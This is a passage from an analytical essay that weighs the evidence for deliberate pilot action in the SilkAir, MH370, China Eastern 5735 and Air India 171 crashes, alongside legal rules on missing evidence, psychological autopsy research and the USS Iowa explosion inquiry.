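The result depends on the assumption of steady acceleration. An aircraft that tipped over sharply and then stopped gaining speed would cover the same distance with a lower final speed. The appeal judges also noted that they had no evidence on whether a falling 737 could exceed the speed it was designed for. Still, nobody at the trial seriously answered Howe, and the judge found the radar data doubtful. That damaged much of the families' case, since one of their experts admitted that his opinion depended on the data being right. Another weakness of the simulations was that the aircraft had gone outside the range of speeds at which anyone had tested a 737.

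Both sides also used the engines as evidence. Investigators found them at high power with the speedbrakes retracted, and the families took this to mean that no one had tried to pull out of the dive. But extra thrust on a 737 tends to raise the nose. Howe suggested that a pilot might have started an emergency descent, perhaps because of a false warning of lost cabin pressure, gone down too fast, and then opened the throttles to recover. The Court of Appeal found Howe's account more convincing than the families'. His account fits the wreckage, but it does not explain why the recorders stopped, and the crew sent no distress call.

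### What the court made of Tsu's record and motive

The families pointed to three incidents in Tsu's last year. In March 1997 he approached Manado, Indonesia, too high, made S-shaped turns to lose height, had to abandon the landing and did not report it. In June, while the aircraft was on the ground, he and his co-pilot from the Manado flight argued about it, and Tsu pulled the voice recorder's circuit breaker. SilkAir reprimanded him and removed him as an instructor. In November he returned to Singapore with an engine problem and did not record that he had landed above the permitted weight.

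In the second incident, Tsu stopped the voice recorder to preserve the recording of the argument. He told his co-pilot first and reset the breaker before takeoff, and the Court of Appeal called his motive specific and one-off. The incident sounds damning because the recorder also stopped on the flight that crashed. It shows that he knew how to stop the recorder and was willing to break a rule about it. But any 737 captain could have found the breaker, so the incident adds only a little to the case that he stopped the recorder again, this time to avoid being recorded. The judges treated the other two incidents as minor, and the trial judge thought that none of the three was really relevant to whether Tsu had crashed the aircraft.

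The families' lawyer argued that motive did not matter, because the families alleged only that a pilot had deliberately forced the aircraft down. Mr Justice Tan Lee Meng replied that anyone who did that must also have meant to kill himself and everyone else, so evidence about the pilots' lives was relevant. He was right about its relevance, because finding no motive makes intent less likely. How much less likely depends on how often such a search finds a motive when a pilot did crash the aircraft deliberately.

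The judge found nothing to suggest suicide in either man. Ward had savings, good reports and no known troubles. Tsu had lost money on shares but still had more assets than debts. He had applied for a mortgage insurance policy that month, which was not unusual, and he died without knowing it had been approved. He was also organising his father's birthday party, due two days after the crash, and the judge thought it unlikely that he would have chosen to cause his father such distress then. This reasoning is fair, but it assumes that a suicidal person plans consistently, and reports of normal behaviour from relatives and colleagues are a weak guide to whether someone is suicidal.

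The judge considered the technical clues one at a time and found a possible innocent explanation for each. He then treated the lack of a motive as a further reason to reject intent. He did not ask how likely it was that, without intent, both recorders would stop, the trim would reach its limit and the aircraft would dive without a distress call, all within eight minutes. An English appeal court later criticised the judge in the Arkhangelsky case for a similar failure to consider the evidence as a whole. Doing so might not have changed the SilkAir result, since one electrical fault could link several of the clues and the judge doubted some of them.

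### Five answers about one crash

| Forum | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian safety committee, December 2000 | What caused the crash? | No evidence to explain it |
| NTSB letter, December 2000 | What caused the crash? | Intentional pilot action can explain it, more likely by the captain |
| Singapore police, December 2000 | Did any of the crew have suicidal tendencies or a motive? | No evidence of either |
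| Singapore courts, 2001 and 2002 | Had the families proved intent, recklessness or wilful misconduct? | No |
| Los Angeles jury, 2004 | Was a parts maker liable for the crash? | Yes |

The Indonesian committee and the NTSB had the same evidence but differed in how much they required before naming a cause. The committee acknowledged that others might draw different conclusions. Only 73% of the aircraft had been salvaged, mostly in small pieces, and the committee would not rule out a mechanical fault in the rest. The NTSB, representing the country that built the aircraft, wrote that no fault had contributed and that a pilot could have recovered but did not try. The committee's caution about a mechanical fault seems justified, since finding no faults in the salvaged pieces does not rule out faults in the missing ones. But its position would leave almost any crash that badly breaks up the aircraft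 unexplained.

The Singapore police investigated the narrower question of whether there were signs of suicide, which the trim and the recorders could not show. They began after the committee disclosed the trim setting in August 1999, and they interviewed more than 160 people in five countries. Their finding does not contradict the NTSB's letter, but it makes the letter's conclusion less probable.

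The courts differed from the NTSB for several reasons. The families had to prove their own case, and, as in the Popi M, it was not enough to show that it was more likely than SilkAir's. The appeal judges added that serious allegations need a higher degree of probability, but the case also failed because they doubted the radar data, the simulations and the trim setting. The courts also had different evidence before them. The NTSB's investigators did not testify, so nobody answered Howe's criticisms of their work. The trial judge set aside the police report because the families' lawyer could not question the people who wrote it, and the Court of Appeal observed that by the same logic he should have set aside the NTSB's views.

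Neither court established that the pilots were innocent. The trial judge held that the families had not proved that the aircraft was deliberately crashed. The Court of Appeal, summarising his judgment, listed a finding that the aircraft "was not intentionally crashed", which is stronger than what he had held.

The jury in Los Angeles held Parker Hannifin, which made the valve that controls the 737's rudder, responsible for the crash and awarded about $44 million to relatives of three victims. Federal law kept the NTSB's conclusions from the jurors. The verdict is hard to reconcile with the work of the Indonesian committee, which had examined the rudder's control unit, including the valve, and found no sign of a fault before impact. In simulations, a jammed rudder alone did not reproduce the descent recorded on radar. Howe had thought an unknown rudder problem was possible but had no positive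 evidence of one. The NTSB had blamed 737 rudders in other crashes, so it was willing to fault an American part.

The influence of self-interest is easiest to see in the lawsuits. In Singapore, the families needed to show misconduct by a pilot, because otherwise SilkAir could cap what it owed at about $75,000 per passenger. In the United States, according to the Singapore High Court, some of the same families blamed the aircraft and disputed the corrected radar data they relied on in Singapore. Similarly, SilkAir told the Singapore court that the cause was unknown, while its insurers sued Boeing over a faulty rudder control or a design defect near the toilet and galley. Lawyers may argue any position the evidence allows, so these claims are a poor guide to what anyone believed.

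Proving that a pilot meant to kill everyone on board might not have helped the families. Under both versions of the treaty, the liability cap is lifted only if the employee was acting within the scope of his employment. The Court of Appeal agreed with SilkAir that suicide and murder fall outside that scope because no airline authorises them. The families would then have needed another way to lift the cap, such as their separate claim that SilkAir should never have let Tsu command the flight.

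## When recorders stop or reports are withheld

In the SilkAir case, both recorders had stopped before the dive, and judges had to decide what the gap meant. Evidence from three later crashes is also missing or withheld. The recorders from Malaysia Airlines flight 370 are missing along with the aircraft. Investigators recovered the recorders from China Eastern flight 5735, but China has not published a final report. There is a good recording from Air India flight 171, but Indian law keeps it from the public, and investigators have not yet published their conclusions. In each case, people have suspected a pilot partly because this evidence is unavailable to them.

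### MH370: a route without a reason

MH370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people on board, left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing early on 8 March 2014. At 1:19 a.m. one of the pilots signed off normally with Malaysian controllers. Within about two minutes the aircraft's transponder stopped replying to their radar. Military radar, which does not need a transponder's reply, tracked the aircraft turning back across the Malay Peninsula and flying up the Strait of Malacca until 2:22.

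The evidence for the next six hours comes from a satellite. The aircraft's satellite terminal exchanged automatic messages with a ground station in Australia, the last of them at 8:19. The messages did not contain a position, but engineers at Inmarsat, the satellite's operator, could work out a distance from the time each signal took:

Distance from satellite to aircraft = (speed of light × delay ÷ 2) − distance from satellite to ground station

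The delay is the signal's round-trip time, minus the time the equipment takes to respond. Points at the same distance from the satellite form a ring on the Earth's surface, so each message puts the aircraft somewhere on a ring. Small shifts in radio frequency, which depend on how the aircraft and satellite are moving, indicated that the aircraft had flown south. The last message was a request to log on again, which the terminal sends when power returns after an outage. Analysts took this to mean that the fuel had run out, so the aircraft probably came down near the last ring, in the southern Indian Ocean. Seabed searches that ended in 2017 and 2018 did not find the wreck, although pieces of the aircraft washed up on western Indian Ocean shores.

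For Malaysia's safety investigation report of July 2018, investigators flew the turn in a simulator and concluded that somebody had made it by hand, because the autopilot would have turned too slowly. They could not rule out a malfunction behind the loss of communications, but they thought it more likely that somebody had switched the systems off or cut their power, "whether with intent or otherwise". They also could not exclude interference by a third party, and they were unable to determine why the aircraft disappeared.

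The captain's home flight simulator is the evidence people most often cite against him. Malaysian police found seven sets of coordinates on it that together form a route from Kuala Lumpur to the southern Indian Ocean. The computer had saved them automatically on 3 February 2014, about five weeks before the flight. The police could not tell whether the points came from one simulated flight or several, and reported nothing unusual beyond game-related simulations.

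How much the files matter depends mostly on that uncertainty. A single simulated flight that ended far out over the southern ocean would be unusual on a hobbyist's computer, and would resemble the altitude settings that Lubitz tried on the flight to Barcelona. It would still be weaker evidence than those settings, which he made in the real aircraft about two hours before he crashed it. Seven points from separate sessions would mean very little, because someone searching a keen hobbyist's files for a route to a particular place has a fair chance of assembling one. The 2018 team also found no marked change in the captain's behaviour before the flight.

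### China Eastern 5735: data without a report

China Eastern flight 5735, a Boeing 737 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou, dived from cruising height on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The NTSB took part in the investigation because the aircraft was American-made, and its laboratory worked on the recorders. In spring 2026 the agency released laboratory data in response to a request under the US Freedom of Information Act.

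The data show both engines' fuel switches moving to cutoff at about 29,000 feet, roughly the aircraft's cruising height, and control movements that opposed each other. The flight data recorder stopped near 26,000 feet. It probably lost power because the engines had stopped, as happened on EgyptAir 990, so the recorder's stopping adds no evidence beyond the fuel switch movements.

It is harder to believe that the switches were moved by accident, because each has to be lifted over a stop and crews have no routine reason to move them in cruise. The Delta captain who moved both by mistake was responding to a warning. Investigators looking for a similar mistake here would check whether the engines were running normally beforehand, whether any warning had appeared and what the pilots said.

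The opposing movements could mean that two people were fighting over the controls, as the NTSB concluded in the EgyptAir case. But one pilot can also push and then pull, and two pilots can work against each other by accident, as the Atlas Air crew apparently did. The crew of flight 5735 included three pilots, and the switch positions do not show who moved the switches. The data recorder also has no data for the last 26,000 feet of the descent. Public tracking data show that the aircraft fell to about 7,400 feet, climbed by more than 1,000 feet and fell again. Somebody may have been trying to save it, or the speed it had built up may have raised the nose.

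The voice recording might answer some of these questions, but China has published neither the audio nor a transcript. In 2024, its aviation regulator said it had found nothing wrong with the aircraft before takeoff, the crew's qualifications or the weather, and did not name a cause. Under Annex 13, the international rules for crash investigations, investigators should publish a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise make a public statement on each anniversary. The NTSB has released measurements but no finding on the cause. The measurements support a strong suspicion that somebody shut down the engines deliberately, but no official report has identified who did so or why.

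### Air India 171: what the recorder showed

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed into a medical college hostel in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) recovered both of the aircraft's recorders. One was too badly damaged to read by normal means. The other had its own backup power supply and held about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio, including the crash.

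The sequence in the AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025) lasts 32 seconds, from takeoff to the end of the recording. The aircraft left the ground at 08:08:39 Greenwich time and reached its top speed of 180 knots about three seconds later. Immediately afterwards the two fuel switches moved from run to cutoff, one second apart. The left engine's switch went back to run at 08:08:52 and the right engine's four seconds later. Both engines relit, and the left one had started to recover when the recording ended at 08:09:11.

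On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not. The bureau paraphrased this exchange without saying which pilot asked the question. The co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring, but that does not identify the voices. The denial is weak evidence because a pilot would probably say the same whether he had moved the switches on purpose, moved them without realising or not touched them. On other flights, an attempt to undo the act was good evidence of a mistake. Moving the switches back to run looks like such an attempt, but one pilot may have been correcting what the other had done.

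Days after the preliminary report came out in July 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had blamed one of the pilots in an early assessment. The AAIB replied that it was too soon for definite conclusions. In August the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told parliament that the preliminary report was based on the facts then available and contained no conclusion.

The monitoring pilot may have made what James Reason calls a slip, meaning to raise the landing gear but operating the fuel switches instead. That pilot normally raises the gear after takeoff, yet investigators found the gear lever still down. But the lever is on the front panel, well away from the fuel switches, and he would have had to lift two switches in turn without noticing. The lever may also have stayed down because the emergency began before anyone could move it.

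### Whose switch had no abnormality

The other innocent explanation is a faulty lock. In 2018 the US aviation regulator warned that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged, and advised airlines to inspect them. The switch on the crashed 787 has a similar design. According to the AAIB, Air India did not do the inspections because they were not compulsory. The airline had replaced the unit containing the switches in 2019 and 2023 for unrelated reasons, and nobody had reported a switch defect since.

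In July 2026 the government told parliament that a detailed examination of a fuel switch had found no abnormality. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) attributed this result to the crashed aircraft, probably by mistake. If the switch had come from that aircraft, the result would have been important evidence against a faulty lock. Eastern Eye and News Arena India both link the examination to another 787, which Air India grounded in February 2026 after its pilot reported a possible switch fault on a flight from London to Bengaluru. Even the IANS account says the tests followed a grounding that February, eight months after the crash.

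IANS's *Air India plane's fuel control switches found to be okay* reported that engineers pushed the switches on the second aircraft with full force parallel to their base plate, and the switches stayed in run. But because the plate is angled, a switch could move to cutoff if somebody pushed it in the wrong direction, according to Northeast Herald. So even a lock without any defect does not entirely rule out accidental movement, though it would take two such movements, one second apart, to produce what the recorder stored. Investigators can learn little from the switches of the crashed aircraft, because fire badly damaged the unit that held them.

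### The objections of pilots and families

Most of what is known about the later investigation comes from a lawsuit. One pilot's father sued after a home visit in which, he said, officials implied that his son had cut the fuel. In July 2026 the AAIB told India's Supreme Court that it had prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind from interviews and records. *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the filing did not name the subject or disclose any findings. Investigators would want such a study whether they suspected a pilot or hoped to clear him, so its existence is not evidence against anybody.

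The bureau also complained that media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". If so, early speculation about intent kept investigators from getting some of the evidence they could have used to test it. Friends and colleagues who expect their statements to be used to blame a dead pilot may leave out his troubles, and an investigator cannot easily tell a guarded witness from one who has nothing to report.

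The Federation of Indian Pilots has objected mostly to the investigators' methods. In August it asked to meet them about how closely their simulator matched the aircraft, how they had lined up the simulations with the flight data, and how they had treated warnings and cockpit workload (Prokerala, *AI-171 crash probe*, 2026). In September it wrote to the aviation minister about unresolved technical discrepancies and asked for a place in any independent review of the draft report (Prokerala, *Pilots' body seeks role in review of Air India AI171 crash report*, 2026). It also wanted the bureau to consider an American firm's findings (Jain, *Air India Crash*, 2026). The federation represents pilots and so has an interest in the answer, but its questions about the simulator are reasonable, since the EgyptAir and SilkAir disputes both depended partly on simulations.

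The most specific challenge comes from the Safety Matters Foundation, one of the groups that went to court. It analysed images of the takeoff and concluded that the ram air turbine, a small emergency propeller that drops into the airflow when the aircraft loses power, came out 2.5 seconds before the switches moved. Wood (2026), in *Air India 787 crash*, presented this as evidence that seemingly clears the pilots. If the foundation is right about the order, something had failed before anyone touched the switches. A pilot might then have moved them deliberately to follow Boeing's procedure for losing both engines, which is to set the switches to cutoff and then back to run.

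This argument is weakest on timing. The foundation has to match the clock on a set of images to the recorder's clock, and an error of three seconds would reverse the order of events. The AAIB put the start of the turbine's hydraulic supply at about 08:08:47, roughly five seconds after the switches moved, and described the engines slowing down as the fuel stopped. A pilot following the restart procedure would also be unlikely to leave the first switch off for about ten seconds, or to deny having moved it. The raw data would probably settle the order, which is a good reason to publish them.

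The final report was not public when the Supreme Court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Mohanty (2026), in *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*, reported that the government's lawyer said the investigation was almost over and asked for two to three more weeks to follow international protocols, and that the judges agreed. That extension runs until about 9 December. There is no official finding yet on who or what moved the switches.

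### When courts hold missing evidence against someone

Under a rule called adverse inference, a judge or jury may assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality and set the damages accordingly.

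Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since 2015, governs the loss of electronic data in American federal lawsuits. It applies when a party loses data it should have kept for current or likely litigation because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure the harm. But the judge may presume the data were unfavourable, or let a jury do so, only after finding that the party acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation".

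Before 2015, some American courts allowed the inference when files were lost through negligence. The committee that drafted the new rule objected that carelessness doesn't support it. People who lose files by accident are about as likely to lose helpful ones as harmful ones, so a careless loss has a likelihood ratio close to one in Bayes' rule. Someone who destroys a file to keep it out of court, however, presumably knows what is in it.

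English courts apply a related principle to witnesses who do not testify. In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a judge may draw an inference from the silence of someone expected to have relevant evidence. The other side must first have produced some evidence on the point, and the judge may not draw the inference if the person has a good reason for staying silent.

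### Silent authorities and dead recorders

The English principle fits China's silence better than Rule 37(e) does, because the NTSB's measurements supply some evidence and the regulator could be expected to explain them. Rule 37(e) does not fit because nobody has shown that China lost the data, and an investigating authority is not normally a party to the families' lawsuits.

Still, inferring intent from a withheld report would harm the pilot, who did not withhold it. An authority might suppress a report because it blames a pilot at a state-owned airline, because it blames the airline's maintenance or supervision, or because officials disagree and nobody wants to sign it. Suppose that authorities stay silent after nine in ten deliberate crashes and six in ten others. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise the probability that a crash was deliberate from a base rate of one in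 400 to only about one in 267. Silence is better evidence about the authority than about the pilot, and it gives outsiders a reason to distrust whatever the regulator says about the crash, including its statement that nothing was wrong with the aircraft before takeoff.

A recorder that stops raises a different problem, because the stoppage can count against someone only if a person caused it. In the SilkAir case, whether a pilot had stopped the recorders was a large part of what the families were trying to prove. The same circularity affects MH370. The loss of the transponder counts as concealment only if somebody switched it off to hide the aircraft, and the 2018 team said only that switching off or a loss of power was more likely than a malfunction. The aircraft's recorders are presumably at the bottom of the ocean, and no party is keeping them from the court.

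In the Air India case, the bureau has a lawful reason for withholding the audio. Yadav reports in *Air India crash report likely in Oct* that the bureau told the Supreme Court the 2025 investigation rules impose an "absolute statutory prohibition" on releasing cockpit recordings to the public, and that it also opposed a parallel inquiry. Many countries restrict such recordings, partly so that pilots will accept a microphone in their workplace. Under the English principle, a legal ban would be a good reason for silence, so a court should not hold the missing audio against the bureau or either pilot.

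Because of the ban, however, the families must accept the bureau's account of a conversation they cannot hear. In the United States, 49 U.S.C. 1154(a) lets a judge listen to a cockpit recording in private and, if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, give the parties to a lawsuit parts of the recording under a protective order. India's government has offered less. In July it promised to give the judges the draft report in a sealed envelope, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). The judges could then read the bureau's reasoning, but without the recording they could not check which pilot asked the question and which one answered.

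## Motive and the psychological autopsy

A psychological autopsy reconstructs a dead person's state of mind. Coroners have used the method since the late 1950s, and India's investigators told the Supreme Court that they had carried one out. Investigators can use the results to explain an act that other evidence has already shown to be deliberate. Using them to help decide whether the act was deliberate is much more contentious, because a depressed or indebted pilot can make an ordinary mistake.

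### How investigators reconstruct a state of mind

According to *The Psychological Autopsy* (Scott, Swartz and Warburton, 2006), the method began when the Los Angeles County coroner's office faced a growing number of drug deaths that it could not class as accident or suicide. The coroner asked Edwin Shneidman, a psychologist at the city's suicide prevention centre, for help, and Shneidman's team began interviewing relatives and friends of the dead.

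In a psychological autopsy, an investigator interviews people who knew the person who died. A parent or partner usually knows the life history best. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* describes a typical interview, which combines open questions with standard questionnaires that can produce a psychiatric diagnosis. The investigator then compares the answers with medical records, bank statements and messages.

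To judge intent, many American investigators start from criteria that a group of coroners, statisticians and researchers published in 1988. Under these criteria, a death is a suicide if the person caused the fatal injury and meant to die from it. Explicit evidence of intent includes a note or a statement to a friend. Implicit evidence includes saying goodbye, preparing for death, taking steps to avoid rescue, an earlier attempt or a recent serious loss. Scott and colleagues cite an early study in which 69% of people who killed themselves had communicated their intention beforehand. The criteria have no weights, so two investigators can agree on every fact and still disagree about intent. Kaya, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemology of death*, point out that the psychological autopsy still has no generally accepted protocol and that its results often depend on the investigator's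 judgment.

### How far to trust the informants

Researchers have used one to ten informants per death, and informants commonly contradict each other, according to *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment*. Informants also know how the person died, which can change how they remember earlier events. A widow whose husband flew into a hill may remember his quiet last weekend as despair. If he had died of a heart attack, she might remember him as tired. *Life Events and Coping Strategies Among Young People Who Died by Suicide* calls this a "search after meaning". Shame or an insurance claim can instead lead relatives to leave things out.

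Heidi Hjelmeland, a Norwegian suicide researcher, and her colleagues made the best-known criticism of the psychological autopsy in 2012. They reviewed the questions interviewers ask to diagnose the dead and argued that relatives and friends cannot reliably answer most of them. A brother may know that a man stopped eating, but he is unlikely to know whether the man felt worthless nearly every day for two weeks, and the interview may take place years later. The researchers concluded that the method should no longer be used for diagnosis and that it cannot support the common claim that about 90% of people who kill themselves have a mental disorder. They would keep the interviews, but with more informants for each death and closer attention to each informant's relationship with the dead person.

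Defenders reply that the diagnoses can be checked. *Are school difficulties an early sign for mental disorder diagnosis* cites studies in which diagnoses from informants agreed with those in medical charts. This supports the diagnoses, but only for people who had seen a doctor, and some relatives may have just remembered what the doctor said. It shows little about people who hid their troubles, as pilots have reason to do, since a psychiatric diagnosis can end a career.

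Other researchers have tried to reduce the bias. *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* compared suicides with natural and accidental deaths, so that informants in both groups were bereaved. Conner, Chapman and colleagues developed 16 items for judging the quality of such studies in *Introducing the psychological autopsy methodology checklist*. These measures improve the research, but they don't answer Hjelmeland's main objection, that some of the questions are about feelings the informant never saw.

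Crash investigators need to know a pilot's intention more than a diagnosis. Intention is in one way easier to establish, because an informant who reports that a pilot threatened to fly into a mountain is repeating what the pilot said, not guessing at feelings. But it is harder to verify, because researchers can check a diagnosis against a medical chart, and no chart records whether a crash was deliberate.

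### How often pilots crash on purpose

Lewis, Forster and colleagues (2014), in *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the United States, 2003-2012*, counted the cases in which the NTSB named suicide as the probable cause and compared the total with earlier decades. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* gives later figures, the first of which partly overlap with theirs.

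| Period | Fatal US accidents | Classed as pilot suicide | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1989 | 5,929 | 10 | 0.17% |
| 1993–2002 | 3,648 | 16 | 0.44% |
| 2003–2012 | 2,758 | 8 | 0.29% |
| Five years before Germanwings | 1,292 | 6 | 0.46% |
| Two years after Germanwings | 454 | 3 | 0.66% |

There were too few suicides for the changes in rate to mean much. At the earlier rate of 0.46%, one would expect about two suicides in the two years after Germanwings, and there were three. Lewis and colleagues mention five crashes from 2003 to 2012 in which the NTSB considered suicide but did not have enough evidence to conclude it. If all five were suicides, the share for that decade would rise from 0.29% to 0.47%.

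These rates come from private flying, mostly in small aircraft, and may not apply to airliners. Fatal airliner crashes are much rarer, and several of the suspected suicides are in dispute. *800 Lives Lost* (Petersen, 2025) ranks pilot suicide as the second greatest cause of commercial air crashes since 2014. Germanwings, the clearest case, accounts for only 150 deaths, so a total near 800 must include crashes whose cause no official investigation has settled.

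*Suicide by aircraft* (Bills, Grabowski and Li, 2005) examined the 37 pilot cases from 1983 to 2003 in which the NTSB had listed suicide as a cause. It matched each with two other accidents by the pilot's sex, the type of flight, the state and the year. All 37 pilots were men on private flights, and 36 were alone, compared with 30 of the 74 pilots in the control group. The paper reports an odds ratio of about 39 for flying alone, with a confidence interval from 5 to 287. To judge whether a crash was suicide, an investigator would instead use the likelihood ratio, which is only about 2.4 (97% divided by 41%) because many pilots who crash by accident are alone too.

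Domestic or social problems appeared in 46% of the suicide cases, legal trouble in 41% and a psychiatric condition in 38%. Bills and colleagues gave no matching figures for the controls, so it is unclear from these percentages how strongly such troubles point to suicide. The researchers also could not compare drug and alcohol use, because 84% of the control pilots had survived and comparable tests were not available. The NTSB (2026) reported that 52.8% of pilots killed in US civil accidents from 2018 to 2022 tested positive for at least one drug, so a positive test by itself is weak evidence of suicide.

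*Analysis of NTSB Aircraft‐Assisted Pilot Suicides* (Politano and Walton, 2016) covered 1982 to 2014. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* reports that 54.9% of the study's 51 pilots had a stressor that the NTSB could identify, most often a relationship problem, and that 7.8% had attempted suicide before. Christopher Kenedi and colleagues searched more widely and found 65 pilot suicides and 13 murder-suicides over 60 years. According to *No Clear Pattern* (Werfelman, 2016), they found no pattern of motives that could help identify dangerous pilots in advance. Divorce, debt and depression are common among people who never harm anyone.

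### When motive decides the classification

Researchers take their cases of pilot suicide from investigators, who may have needed a motive before they would call a crash suicide. Lewis and colleagues say the NTSB must have significant supporting evidence to do so, such as a note, a witness or signs of suicidal thinking. Investigators are therefore more likely to call a crash an accident if the pilot kept his troubles to himself.

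A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the statistics. Suppose 100 pilots crash on purpose and investigators can find serious personal trouble in the lives of 60, while 20% of pilots who crash by accident have similar troubles. If investigators class a crash as suicide only when they find such trouble, they will count 60 suicides, all with a motive. A researcher using their files will conclude that motives are five times as common in suicides as in accidents (100% against 20%), when they are actually three times as common (60% against 20%).

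The mistake is worse for pilots with no known troubles. Of the 100 pilots who crashed on purpose, 40 had clean histories, compared with 80% of those who crashed by accident, so a clean history should halve the odds of intent. But the files record none of those 40 crashes as deliberate, which makes a clean history seem to prove innocence. A court that relied on crash statistics could easily give too much weight to the lack of a motive, which counted against suicide in the SilkAir case.

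In practice the NTSB's filter is looser than in the example. One of the eight pilots in the 2003–2012 group was a 26-year-old who rented a Cessna, circled about four times and descended into a wood. He had no drugs in his body and nobody reported a motive, yet the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. Nearly half of Politano and Walton's pilots had no identified stressor. The filter may depend more on whether the pilot announced his intent. Half of the pilots in the Lewis group left a suicide message, as did 51% in the Bills group, whereas researchers who study suicides in general usually find notes in well under half. Pilots might be unusually keen to explain themselves, but investigators also probably missed some suicides by pilots who left no message. Bills and colleagues excluded more than ten crashes in which suicide was possible but the evidence was inconclusive.

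Researchers could avoid this problem by having some analysts classify the crashes from physical evidence alone, while others, who don't know the classifications, investigate the lives of all the pilots in the same way. None of these studies did that.

### The explosion on the USS Iowa

A notorious case of using a dead man's motives to explain a disaster is the explosion aboard the American battleship Iowa. On 19 April 1989, during a gunnery exercise north-east of Puerto Rico, powder exploded in the centre gun of the ship's second turret, killing 47 sailors. The crew loaded such guns with a powered rammer, which pushed a shell into the open breech and then, more slowly, bags of powder. The powder went off before anyone had closed the breech, and the fire spread through the turret.

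Several facts suggested an accident. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy* records that the crew was loading an unauthorised combination of shell and powder, and that the powder bags carried a warning against use with shells of that weight. Of the 51 posts in the turret that required formally qualified sailors, only 13 had them. The man working the centre gun's rammer had never operated it in a live firing. Just before the explosion, someone in the turret reported an unidentified problem with that gun.

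Suspicion fell on Clayton Hartwig, the centre gun's captain, after his family told the Navy about a life insurance policy that paid $100,000 for accidental death and named a friend on the ship as beneficiary. Investigators learned that Hartwig owned publications with instructions for making explosive devices, had reportedly talked about ways of dying and had fallen out with the friend. He was also reported to have attempted suicide at school, which his family disputed. Navy sources leaked a story to the press about a homosexual affair gone wrong, but nobody ever found evidence for it. Rear Admiral Richard Milligan, who led the Navy's inquiry, did not mention in his report that the insurance policy was more than two years old.

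After long interrogations, one sailor implicated Hartwig, then withdrew his statement when asked to sign it. Naval investigators gave the statement to two FBI agents without telling them he had withdrawn it, and told them the explosion was sabotage. In what the FBI called an equivocal death analysis, the agents concluded that Hartwig had killed himself and staged his death to look like an accident. They relied on other people's interviews and did none of their own, which is a large part of how their analysis differed from a full psychological autopsy. Canter, in *Psychological Autopsies*, doubts that the FBI's method is valid.

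In September 1989 the Navy announced that Hartwig had most probably put a detonating device between the powder bags. Admiral Carlisle Trost, then head of the Navy, had endorsed this finding on a preponderance of the evidence. The physical evidence for a device was already disputed. Milligan's team thought traces on the shell came from an electronic timer, but FBI chemists thought they probably came from a solvent used to free the shell after the explosion. The Navy then proposed that the device was a chemical igniter, and Hartwig remained its suspect.

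The House Armed Services Committee was unconvinced and asked the American Psychological Association for help. The association organised a panel of 12 psychologists, as *APA's Expert Panel in the Congressional Review of the USS Iowa Incident* (1993) recounts. A later analysis of 14 expert reports to the committee found that 11 were critical of the conclusions about Hartwig. The experts' own judgments also varied considerably and agreed only on broad points, which gives little reason for confidence in the method even when better practitioners use it. A House subcommittee decided in March 1990 that the case against Hartwig was "only a hypothesis, and a tenuous one at that", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The Navy replied that it had run more than 20,000 technical tests and ruled out the possible accidental causes, the Roanoke Times reported.

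In those tests, the Navy had examined whether ramming the powder too far could set it off, but it had used bags that mostly contained wooden pellets. Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, working for Congress's auditors, found that the rammer had pushed the bags about 24 inches too far. In half-scale experiments, a hard impact could break the pellets at the front of one bag, and burning fragments could then ignite the black powder on the next. On 24 May 1990 the Navy dropped real bags in a test that Sandia had asked for, and on the eighteenth drop the powder exploded and destroyed the apparatus.

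The next day Frank Conahan, of what was then the General Accounting Office (GAO), presented Sandia's findings on the igniter to the Senate. Conahan (1990) reported in *Battleships* that calcium and chlorine, which the Navy had treated as traces of a device, were present throughout the turrets of three battleships. The Navy had based its claim of abnormal concentrations on a single fibre, which it could no longer find.

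None of this proved that the explosion was an accident. Overramming seemed to cause an explosion only at high speed, and Sandia could establish only that the rammer had moved at two feet per second or more, though it could reach almost fourteen. Nobody knew why the rammer had gone too far, and some Navy engineers thought the drop tests unrealistic. According to GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), Sandia's final position was that it could neither confirm nor disprove a deliberate act. In October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, Trost's successor, said there was no "clear and convincing proof" against Hartwig and expressed regret to his family. Kelso was applying a higher standard than Trost had, but by then the evidence would probably not have met Trost's standard either.

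The Navy had treated the list of causes it had tested as complete, which is the mistake the House of Lords identified in the Popi M case. The material about Hartwig made the remaining explanation feel less like a guess. It also seems to have influenced how investigators read the chemistry, since traces of calcium on a warship look suspicious mainly to someone who already expects a bomb. They gave less attention to the fact that Hartwig was not on the duty list for the gun until the night before the explosion, so he would have had little time to plan it.

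### Whether motive should count

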